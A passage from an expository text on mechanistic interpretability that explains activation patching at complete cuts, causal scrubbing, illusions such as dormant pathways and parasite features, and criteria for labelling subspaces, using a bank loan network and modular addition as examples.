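*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) defines a site as a cut if the states there, together with things that both runs share, such as the network's weights, determine the output. All influence of the input on the output must pass through the site. The paper identifies two kinds of complete cut in a language model. One consists of every word position in a single layer, provided that each layer takes input only from the layer before. The other is the state at the last position after the last layer, from which the model computes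 the next word. A single position in a middle layer is usually only a partial cut, because the output also depends on the other positions.

The total effect is the change in the output when the source input replaces the whole base input. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that whole-state patching at a complete cut reproduces this effect exactly. Patching gives every state at the cut the value it had in the source run. Everything later in the network depends only on those states and on things the two runs share, so the output is the same as in the source run.

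Patching at a partial cut can move the answer by less or more than the total effect. In one example, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching the state at either word alone, early in the network, moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. In another model, Pythia-410m, patching both words at two of the middle layers moved the answer by about 120% of the total effect. This was the only one of seven models in which whole-state patching exceeded the total. The patched run mixed states from two reviews, and the mixture moved the answer further than the source review did.

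The result about complete cuts gives researchers a standard for comparison, though it doesn't show how a network works, since it also holds for one with random weights. If z screens off its complement at a complete cut, swapping z alone must produce the entire total effect, and swapping the complement alone must produce none of it.

In the bank's network, the layer of 4,096 numbers is a complete cut if every detail of the application has to pass through it, but not if the network also sends the applicant's age straight to a later layer. Similarly, a recurrent network's state at one step is a complete cut only if the inputs that arrive afterwards are the same in both runs.

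### The procedure

The full test has four parts:

1. Swap the subspace between two inputs and hold the complement fixed. The output should change by the total effect.
2. Hold the subspace fixed and resample the complement, which means replacing it with the values it takes on other inputs, chosen at random. The output should stay the same.
3. Do both again, but record the next value of the subspace instead of the output. This tests closure.
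4. Repeat everything on inputs that played no part in finding the subspace.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting the complement to zero may disrupt the network in ways that never occur naturally. If the answer then changed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the complement had mattered or the network had broken down. Resampled values at least come from real inputs, although combining a new complement with the old subspace values may still produce a state that the network has never processed.

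*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a resampling test on a network that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The researchers suspected that 11 of the network's channels (separate maps of the maze within a layer) tracked the cheese's position. Replacing the values in these channels with values from another maze barely changed the mouse's behaviour if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but changed it substantially if the cheese was elsewhere. So the channels affected the mouse's behaviour mainly by carrying information about the cheese's position.

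This experiment is a case of causal scrubbing, which resamples anything that shouldn't matter if a hypothesis is true. Geiger and colleagues describe the method as filling the connections that the hypothesis leaves out with values from random inputs, and resampling the connections it includes only from inputs that agree on the relevant variable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects even numbers. Replacing its activity on one even number with its activity on another should change nothing.

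An opaque subspace has no label, such as "even" or "cheese at the top", to determine which inputs agree. The researcher can still run the test by using the coordinates themselves and counting two inputs as agreeing when their values of z are close.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three ways to test a hypothesis about a network, and full causal abstraction as the strictest. One reason to do the first part of the procedure is that resampling mostly checks that the output stays the same when it should, but a subspace also has to change the output in the right way when its value changes.

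The researcher also needs a baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) examines networks that decode speech from brain activity. The experimenters copied a few selected channels from one recording and filled the rest from another recording chosen at random. They compared this with copying an equally large random set of channels and with copying every channel. The selected channels consistently did better than random ones. At the bank, the researcher could use a random two-dimensional subspace as her baseline.

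### Scoring what remains

No real network is likely to pass perfectly, so the result should be a number. The three-unit network shows how to calculate one. Let the base state be (1, 2, 5), with z = 3, and the source state (5, 1, 2), with z = 6. The table gives the change in z′ after each swap:

| Swap | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Subspace only | 2.4 | 2.4 |
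| Complement only | 0 | −0.6 |

In the altered network, swapping the subspace has 133% of the effect of swapping the whole state, because holding the complement fixed removes its opposing effect. Someone who tried only this swap might mistake the result for a great success. Tanyel and Ayvaz find that learned subspaces often have larger effects than the whole state. The complement's own effect shows that the subspace doesn't screen it off. Dividing the size of that effect by the total effect gives a score of 0.6/1.8, or one third, compared with zero in the original network.

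The researcher should average the absolute values of the leaks over many pairs, because leaks in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. She should also repeat the test at many values of the subspace. If the output is the product of a number in the subspace and a number in the complement, changing the complement has no effect when the subspace holds zero but a large effect when it holds ten.

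If a network answers "approve" or "refuse", she should measure the probabilities as well as count the answers. The complement could lower the probability of approval from 95% to 60%, a considerable effect, without changing the answer.

Sun scores closure by how well an operation on the retained features reproduces the effect of transforming the input itself. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the operation does no better than leaving the features alone. In an idealised linear setting, the score falls short of 1 by κ/√(1 + κ²), where κ is the strength of the flow from discarded information into the retained features, divided by how much those features change by themselves. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions retained. In linear networks that Sun trained, the score correlated at −0.97 with κ but only 0.50 with the effective number of dimensions.

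So a larger subspace isn't necessarily a more closed one. But the formula doesn't carry over to real vision networks, where its predicted scores were 0.40 to 0.65 too high. Sun also found that a randomly chosen operation could score better than a properly fitted one on a geometric measure of similarity but still ruin the network's later behaviour. Scores should therefore measure effects on later computation, not only distances between activation states.

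### What approximate screening off allows people to conclude

*Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008), which groups the three-letter units of the genetic code, states that data never satisfy the lumpability condition exactly. Barnett and Seth likewise expect many systems to have no perfectly independent summary, but they consider near-independence useful. They suggest that a departure from independence could count as small if it is statistically insignificant. That standard is risky here because, with only a few tests, even a large departure may be insignificant. Reporting the size of the departure with a margin of error is better.

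A small leak justifies predictions about similar inputs and interventions. The researcher can tell from a new application's position on her graph what the network will probably answer, even without a label for the subspace.

The same reasoning lets her compare networks whose workings she can't describe. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, assume that altering components unrelated to a behaviour leaves the correct interpretation of the network unchanged. They alter such components to make several variants of each model, then compare the variants' internal states. On sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink, models from the same family had average similarity scores of 0.73 and 0.92, against 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. This comparison, which didn't require a description of either family's method, agrees with earlier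 findings that the two families solve the task differently.

A small leak at each step can add up to a large error over many steps. Suppose that x₃ stays at 1 in the altered network and the researcher predicts z ignoring the leak. Her prediction is off by 0.2 after one step, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three, and the error approaches 1. If the network multiplied z by more than 1 at each step, the error would grow without limit. In vision networks, Sun found that scores stayed level over repeated colour rotations but fell from 0.76 to 0.48 over repeated heat diffusion.

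A subspace can screen off the rest of the network without being the smallest one that does. Any larger subspace that contains it will also screen off its own complement, and the whole layer does so trivially because it leaves nothing out. Screening off is therefore interesting only if the subspace is small, so the researcher should check whether one dimension would work as well as two.

Finally, an average score doesn't show which cases fail. Suppose resampling the complement changes the network's answer on 1% of applications. These might be borderline cases scattered along the line between approvals and refusals, in which case her two coordinates describe the network's decisions well. Or they might nearly all come from self-employed applicants, for whom the network relies on something else in the layer. The score would be the same either way, so she has to look at the applications whose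 answers changed before she can tell a self-employed applicant that his position on the graph determined the answer.

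## Checking that the effect belongs to the network

A swap puts the network into a state that it did not reach by itself. If the answer then changes as predicted, the cause may be a computation that the network normally performs, or one that happens only because of the swap. The researcher at the bank has to rule out the second possibility, because the network refused a real applicant without any swap. Researchers have described four overlapping ways in which a swap can have an effect that the network doesn't produce in ordinary use.

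### Dormant pathways

Swapping activations along a direction changes the answer only if the two inputs differ along it and the later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) pointed out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these two properties can come from different components of the direction.

The simplest example is a network with three units between its input, a number x, and its output, the same number. Units 1 and 3 each hold a copy of x and unit 2 always holds 0, so every input produces a state of the form (x, 0, x). The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output but no input changes it. Only unit 3 carries x to the output.

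With 2 as the base input and 6 as the source, the states are (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6). A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes units 1 and 2 equally and leaves unit 3 as it was. Units 1 and 2 sum to 2 in the base state and 6 in the source state, so the swap adds 2 to each. The new state is (4, 2, 2) and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, the same as for the source input. The difference between the inputs in unit 1 normally has no effect on the output, but the swap moves half of it into unit 2, which does affect the output.

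The tests for screening off don't detect this. Swapping the complement instead gives (4, −2, 6), and the output stays at 2. The same happens with any other pair of inputs. So the direction produces all of the total effect and its complement produces none, even though unit 2 never does anything when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary, John and the drink. To answer correctly, the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had traced this signal from layers 7 and 8 to layers 9, 10 and 11, and had found no significant contribution from the MLP block in layer 8. An MLP block expands a state into a larger set of hidden units, here 3,072, then multiplies the result by a matrix that reduces it to 768 numbers. The matrix cancels any change along at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions,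 so there are many disconnected directions.

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the hidden units of this block, and separately on the layer's main state, the 768 numbers to which each block adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

| Swap | MLP block | Main state |
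|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping the whole MLP block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping a single direction within the block removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part, even though that part has no effect by itself. The direction in the main state kept most of its effect after the same treatment, and after further experiments they were convinced that the model does use that direction.

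Their main check is to remove the disconnected part. This is easy to do on an MLP block, because the hidden units affect the rest of the network only through a single known matrix. They also think that dormant pathways explain a puzzling result from other researchers, who found that changing a layer's weights can change a fact that a model states, even when the model doesn't seem to store the fact in that layer. Such an edit could work by opening a dormant pathway.

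Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, published a reply in 2024. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reply as arguing that a faithful representation may well lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so relying on such directions doesn't make an intervention unfaithful. The three-unit network also illustrates this. It writes x along (1, 0, 1), half of which is in the disconnected unit 1. Someone who treated any disconnected part as proof of an illusion would have to reject the direction in which the network stores its input. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote the reply as interpreting well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

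The example also depends on the choice of axes, which makes it less clear-cut than it looks. The directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1) are at right angles, so they can also serve as axes for the space. The state varies along (1, −1, 2), but this doesn't affect the output. A change along (1, −1, −1) would affect the output, but the state never varies in that direction. On these axes, the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0) carries x to the output.

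Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in their small network, but they argue that it isn't in GPT-2, because new axes that made the MLP direction look genuine would have to mix activations from different components. This answers the reply if a network's division into components is a fact about how it computes, but not if it is only a convenient way for engineers to lay out the arithmetic. The dispute has continued in work on the other three problems.

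### States outside the normal range

No input to the three-unit network produces the state (4, 2, 2), because unit 2 is always 0 and units 1 and 3 are always equal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* investigates how often swaps create such states, which it calls divergent, and when they matter.

Divergence is hard to avoid. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a state √2 from the centre, outside the disc. Some pair of natural states will combine into a state outside the natural set unless that set fills a box whose sides line up with the axes of the swap. In the paper's measurements of three common methods, including a version of DAS, the states after an intervention differed from natural states by more than natural states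 differ among themselves, even when the intervention had the predicted effect on behaviour.

Some divergence is harmless. If a later layer uses only the sign of a number, and natural values run from −5 to 5, a swap that produces 40 has the same effect as one that produces 4. Divergence is pernicious when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. The network may then give the predicted answer by the wrong route, which makes a false hypothesis look right, or its behaviour may change in ways that the tested inputs don't reveal.

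Distance from the natural states does not distinguish the two kinds. In the small network, swapping unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine swap, gives (2, 0, 6). This state is about 2.8 from the nearest natural state, while (4, 2, 2) is about 2.4 from its nearest. But (2, 0, 6) differs from the natural state (6, 0, 6) only in unit 1, which does not affect the output, whereas most of the output from (4, 2, 2) comes from unit 2, which no input activates.

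Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made. Both swaps make the network output 6, so neither would mislead someone who only wanted to predict the output after a swap. But the (4, 2, 2) swap would mislead someone who wanted to know which units carry x. Likewise, a change that doesn't affect a deep network's final answer may still alter its intermediate layers, which can mislead anyone making claims about those layers.

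The proposed remedy adds a term called the counterfactual latent loss to the training of the subspace, which penalises swaps that produce unnatural states. In the same setting as the earlier Alpaca experiment, this term reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A second version penalises divergence only along the dimensions that affect behaviour. In artificial tasks, this version made the swaps work better on inputs unlike those used in training. The researchers present the method as a first step, partly because it reduces divergence in general instead of identifying the pernicious cases.

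Divergence from natural states can also make a good subspace look worse than it is. If resampling the complement changes the answer, the complement may matter in ordinary use, or the mixture of old and new values may have activated something that no real input would. The change is therefore stronger evidence against the subspace when the mixed states are close to natural ones.

### Effects larger than the whole

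In GPT-2's main state, swapping one direction removed 140.7% of the model's preference for the right name, more than the 123.6% removed by swapping the entire state, which includes that direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this happens, using an approximation that holds to first order, meaning that the output responds in proportion to small changes in the state. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient, which records how much the output rises per unit of change in each coordinate. Swapping the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

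(w·d)(d·Δ)

which is the output's sensitivity to d times the difference between the inputs along d. For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ. So one part can exceed the whole only if the other parts, taken together, push the output back.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and swapping along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the two inputs don't differ there. Swapping along the perpendicular direction moves that coordinate by −0.354.

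If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest effect that any single direction can have, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In the example, θ is 45 degrees and the formula gives 1.207. The angle is much wider in real language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7 degrees just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, and at that angle the formula gives about 3.3. So some direction usually has around three times the effect of the whole state, and a search that selects for large effects will tend to find a direction close to it.

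One published case is a direction for sentiment that Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024. It scored 109.8% in the language model Pythia-1.4b, on a scale where patching the whole state at the same site scores exactly 100%. The excess may be noise. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, they got 114.7%, with a margin of error from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%. The score was not reliably above 100% in any of the seven models they tried, though it reached 198.8% in one. The code also trained the direction at one word but tested it at every word, so the direction was never trained to score high on this test.

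The excess is much clearer when researchers train and test the direction at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for sentiment at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state gives exactly the total effect. In six small models, the directions DAS found had 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect.

The training objective was mostly responsible. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which penalises any probability short of certainty on the predicted answer. It therefore keeps rewarding a larger effect after the swap has moved the output as far as the source input would. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error, which penalises moving the output by more or less than the total effect. They ran both on fourteen models and a wide range of tasks, starting from the same random directions. The typical effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total with cross-entropy,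 depending on the model, and within about 3% of the total with the squared error.

An excess could also be genuine, as in the altered three-unit network from the discussion of leaks, where the subspace's effect exceeded the total effect because its complement pushed the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for something similar in tasks about grammatical number, where the two subjects in each pair had differed in meaning as well as number. They made new pairs that differed only in number, and the learned direction's effect still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task.

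Earlier in the network, the excess often comes from attention, the mechanism by which one word position takes in information from others. In a film review containing the word "cherished", swapping the whole state at that word in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while swapping along the learned direction moved it by 0.86. The learned-direction swap made the last word attend to "cherished" much more than it ordinarily does, and holding the later attention patterns fixed removed 89% of the learned effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found 4,300 sites, out of 18,221, where a learned direction changed the answer but swapping the whole state did not detectably move it the right way. Most of these learned effects were small.

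They recommend that anyone reporting a learned effect first measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, once alone and once together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference. The researcher should then report the learned effect divided by this reference, and not count a ratio above 1 as extra evidence about the site. If patching the whole state has no effect but the learned direction does, the result is not evidence that the network uses the site. Repeating the swap with attention held fixed shows how much of the effect runs through attention.

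The researcher at the bank could also avoid much of the problem by training her subspace differently. Her original plan, which used cross-entropy, would favour coordinates that push the answer further than the source application does. She could instead train the subspace to match the effect of swapping the whole layer. The exact target matters, because inside their networks Tanyel and Ayvaz still found an excess when they trained to match the total effect of the input, but very little when they trained to match the effect of swapping the whole state at the same site.

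This check measures only the size of an effect. It misses the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the small network, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole state, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the network uses a subspace. A ratio above 1 doesn't show that a subspace is an illusion either, because the check also flags the direction in GPT-2's main state that Makelov and colleagues judged to be genuine.

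### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues use a thought experiment about grammar to introduce a more general problem. In English, the form of a verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", but not on the subject's gender. They imagine adding one unit to a middle layer of a language model that handles this correctly. The unit holds −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no connections to later layers, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

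The model already has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A researcher can choose another direction at 45 degrees to both that one and the new unit. Swapping activations along this chosen direction between "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" changes the verb from "is" to "are". By the usual standard, the researcher has found a variable that makes feminine subjects take plural verbs, but the model follows no such rule.

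Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into groups, with an unrelated steering direction, which changes the output. A steering direction doesn't have to track any property of the input. For instance, moving a model's state along some direction might add a constant to the answer of every sum, even if the state doesn't vary along that direction with any property of the sums in ordinary use.

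The kind of alignment map makes a difference. When a researcher swaps one coordinate of a linear map, the base state b becomes

b + (r·(s − b)) w

where s is the source state, r is the direction along which the map reads the difference between the inputs, and w is the direction along which it changes the state. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. A general linear map allows them to differ, so it can read the difference in gender and write it, as strongly as necessary, into the direction that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever the model has a suitable steering direction and the groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

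They then looked for parasites in ordinary language models, without adding any units. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the state, applied a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of them. In Pythia-1b, such a swap was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. Restricting the search to rotations therefore doesn't reliably prevent parasites.

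English verbs don't agree with gender, so that parasite is unlikely to fool anyone. The second task, two-digit addition, had a much more plausible hypothesis. A model that adds 27 and 64 might compute whether 7 + 4 is more than 9 and store the result as a yes-or-no variable for carrying the one. If so, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. An established benchmark for interpretability methods includes this variable. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right, but the more flexible maps appeared to succeed.

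Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that this was a parasite too.

- They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by every number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. At least 96.6% of these swaps succeeded, although no method of addition has a use for a carry that adds 7.
- Deleting the two-dimensional subspace barely affected the model's ordinary arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%.
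- They moved sums to points all over the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how each answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For real agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions where the model produced singular and plural verbs.

The swaps that add other numbers are the most persuasive evidence, because they show that the method would have succeeded whether or not the hypothesis was true. The deletion result is weaker because, as Sutter and colleagues note, language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. They also accept that Llama may store a carry in a non-linear form that none of these maps can find. Their result shows that the successful swaps aren't evidence for the variable, but it doesn't rule the variable out.

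Sutter and colleagues regard the dormant-pathway illusion that Makelov and colleagues described as a special case of a parasite. They object that the map joins directions that have nothing to do with each other in the model's own computation, not that it uses directions that later layers ignore. The model may use a discriminative direction for something else, and a steering direction may vary naturally on other inputs. A parasitic swap can therefore produce a state within the normal range, so a check for divergence would miss the swap.

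It is hard to say when two directions are unrelated, and Sutter and colleagues admit they have no complete definition. They offer two signs that should usually be enough. One is that the directions concern properties that are unconnected in the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect how far the state must move along the steering direction to change the output.

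### Running the checks without a label

A convincing label would not have exposed any of these problems, and in two cases the label made a doubtful result easier to believe. "Carrying the one" was a plausible label because schoolchildren learn to add that way, Llama adds correctly, and the swaps had the predicted effect. The label for the direction in GPT-2's MLP block, the position of the repeated name, was also plausible because the model uses that information elsewhere.

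The researcher at the bank has no label, but she can still run most of the checks because they use only activation states, weights and answers. The main exception is the argument that gender and verb number have no connection in the data, which depends on knowing what both directions represent. Without labels, she would have to rely on how the directions interact inside the network.

She could start with her graph of the two coordinates, moving applications to points all over it and marking where the network approves them. If her subspace is genuine, these approvals should fall on the same side of the line as the applications the network approves without her intervention. If the unmoved applications separate into approvals and refusals from left to right, but the answer changes only when she moves an application up or down, she has probably combined a direction that merely correlates with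 approval and one that changes the answer.

She could also train the same kind of map, with the same number of dimensions, to make the network follow an absurd rule, such as approving only applicants born on odd-numbered days. If swaps made with this map worked on new applications about as well as her original ones, she would have little reason to think that the network uses her two coordinates to decide who gets a loan.

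## Trying to say what the subspace means

Suppose the two coordinates at the bank pass all these checks. The researcher knows that the network uses them and that nothing else in the layer affects its answers, but she can give the loan officers only a pair of numbers. To label the coordinates, she has to go back to the applications and work out what the numbers depend on.

### A procedure for labelling

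She first collects inputs that move the component. She should sample its whole range and look for pairs of applications that read almost alike but lie far apart on her graph. Many researchers look only at the inputs on which a component is most active, which shows one end of its range. She can also edit an application one entry at a time and record how far its point moves. If the point moves when she changes the length of a job but not when she changes the postcode, she has a clue to the label.

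Next she proposes a description that could turn out to be false. "Financial stability" would fit almost any pattern of approvals, while "at least two years with the present employer" is either true or false of each application. She uses the description to predict the coordinate's value on new applications. She should write some of these herself to separate properties that usually go together, such as a high salary and a long time in the job. She should also try to label a random direction in the same way, because a description can predict a feature's activity well even when the feature is an artefact.

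Good predictions show that the coordinate varies with the property described, but the coordinate may track something else more closely. She can test this with causal scrubbing, by taking the coordinate's values from applications that are alike under the description and swapping each one into the same base application. If the network's answers differ, the coordinate carries information that the description leaves out.

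Finally, she looks for applications on which the coordinate gets the property wrong. Many philosophers think that something can represent a property only if it can also misrepresent it, so an error need not count against the label.

### The standard a label must meet

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes this idea from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns it into something researchers can test. In one of her hypothetical examples, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if something in the model represents parts of speech and has got this one wrong. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

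- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A probe can test the first condition. The mutual information between the activations h and a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The probe's average loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. Subtracting the loss from H(Z), the uncertainty before the activations are known, therefore gives a minimum for the information they carry about the property. If half the inputs have the property, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

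Carrying information is not enough to give the subspace a meaning, since even tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out.

Harding tests whether a system uses the information by removing it and checking whether the system performs worse. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information, the change has to make the property harder to read for every plausible probe, while leaving everything else intact. In her example, "The man with the children … at us", the model should prefer "waves" to "wave". If the model relies on whether each noun is singular or plural, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same state may also hold the sentence's grammatical structure, and damaging that could also make the model choose the wrong verb. The supposed "carry"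 variable in Llama's arithmetic would probably have failed this test, because deleting its subspace barely affected the sums.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the third condition with a task whose input is two shapes and two faces. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A simple causal model has one variable for whether the shapes match and another for whether the faces match. Suppose both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the face variable to "different". The variable now misrepresents the faces, which makes the final answer wrong.

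In practice, a component's mistake can be hard to distinguish from a bad label. Suppose a researcher labels one coordinate "steady employment". A nurse has worked for ten years without a break, but at three different hospitals. Her coordinate is low, and the network rejects her application. When the researcher raises the coordinate to a value typical of steadily employed applicants, the network approves the application. Either the coordinate misrepresents the nurse's employment, or it correctly represents how long she has been with her present employer and the label is wrong.

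The other errors can help decide. If nearly all of them involve people who changed employers, the second label is better. If they have no pattern, and the network also predicts repayment badly in those cases, they are more likely to be real mistakes. Harding similarly ties correctness to the task, since a system that processes an input as though it had a property it lacks will usually, though not always, perform worse.

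An opaque component has no label, so there is no standard by which it could be correct or incorrect. A researcher can still look at the loans the network misjudged, because a component's failures may hint at what it normally tracks.

*Representation in large language models* leaves out the third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also objects that Harding judges a component relative to one task, which makes claims about representation less general. That objection matters less here, because a claim about screening off is already limited to one behaviour. Harding regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. Even so, a label that fails the information or use condition describes something other than what the network relies on.

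### Why a label may be missing

If no description meets this standard, the network may be using an alien concept, but the researcher has to distinguish this from other possible explanations.

Perhaps nobody has looked hard enough, in which case the best description should keep improving as more people try. She could test this by giving the same applications to loan officers, accountants and fraud investigators, and scoring each group's descriptions on new cases. If all the groups stop improving at about the same accuracy and fail on the same applications, more effort of that kind is unlikely to help.

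Or she may have chosen bad axes within a sound subspace. Screening off is a property of the whole plane, so it doesn't depend on which axes she draws. If one coordinate is income plus debt and the other is income minus debt, neither has an obvious name, but turning the axes by 45 degrees gives income and debt. Bad axes may also be why some autoencoder features change between training runs while the region they occupy stays much the same. She can check by testing descriptions against every direction in the plane, as well as angles and distances. Trying so many possibilities makes a lucky fit more likely, so she has to test the best-fitting description on new applications.

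A component can also mix several properties. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, studied this with artificial images of coloured shapes, varying how often red went with triangles. As the association grew stronger, the network's directions for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, which raised the score for red in a test of which concepts mattered for recognising striped triangles. Inputs that break the association, such as red circles, can expose such a mixture.

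If the mixed component is a single number, no choice of axes will separate the properties. But if it screens off its complement, the later layers can't separate them either, so two applications with the same value get the same answer even if their incomes and debts differ. The network's decision then depends on the mixture itself, and a formula such as "income minus a third of debt" may be the best available label.

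The meaning of a component may also shift with context. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. Many of the same features looked more specific on the examples from the whole dataset that activated them most. A description that works within each group of inputs but not across groups is a sign that the meaning is shifting. At the bank, one coordinate might follow length of employment for salaried applicants and savings for the self-employed. Because the subspace screens off the rest of the layer, a given position on the graph leads to the same answer in both groups. The groups differ only in what puts an applicant at that position, so she could describe the coordinate's effect once and its causes separately for each group.

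Some components have a causal role but don't represent anything in the input. The essay's example is a counter that records how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter would be hard to interpret by comparing it with the program's inputs and outputs, but its purpose would be obvious to someone who understood the program. The selection vector in the motion and colour network is similar. A description of such a component's causal role should predict its values and effects better than any description of the input does.

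The essay uses the counter to challenge what it calls the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that a long enough list of features, each with its own meaning, would describe everything a network does. It accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, but doubts that they represent all of them that way. One reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player might consult a stored rule about how knights move, but something has to apply the rule, and at some point the explanation must reach a mechanism that behaves correctly without consulting a rule. A network could therefore move knights correctly without any component that represents the rule.

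A longer list of features can also be less informative. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six directions are enough. An autoencoder with spare capacity might find nine, one for each combination. All nine would be easy to label, but the list would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

The remaining possibility is that the component represents an alien concept. No single experiment can establish this, so the researcher has to rule out the alternatives. Her case would be stronger if separately trained networks developed the same component, since that would make an accident of training less likely. It would also help if the component predicted repayment on new applications, which would suggest that it tracks something real. Her case would be stronger still if people who had studied hundreds of examples couldn't guess the component's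 values.

### Addition on a circle

Components that match no obvious concept sometimes have a precise mathematical description. The best-known example comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Chan and colleagues. They studied a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

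Labels such as "large" or "even" would not have helped anyone understand this network. Nanda and colleagues found that it stored each number a as pairs of values,

cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113)

for five different whole numbers k, called frequencies. Each pair puts a at some angle on a circle, and adding two numbers becomes adding their angles. The network did this with products of the stored values, following the school identity

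cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a matching one for sines. It then scored every possible answer c by adding up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), each of which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one frequency, the best answers would be almost tied. With k = 1, an answer wrong by one still scores 0.998. With k = 50, the same wrong answer scores −0.935, so a combination of frequencies picks out the right answer clearly. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by examining the weights and deleting frequencies. Performance suffered only when they deleted frequencies in the account.

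The subspace was hard to interpret partly because of the choice of axes. Each stored value rises and falls in a wave as *a* increases, while the angle has a simple meaning. Researchers also lacked a ready way to describe it, since people don't normally add by rotating points around circles. The mathematics was about two centuries old, but researchers had to think of applying it to addition.

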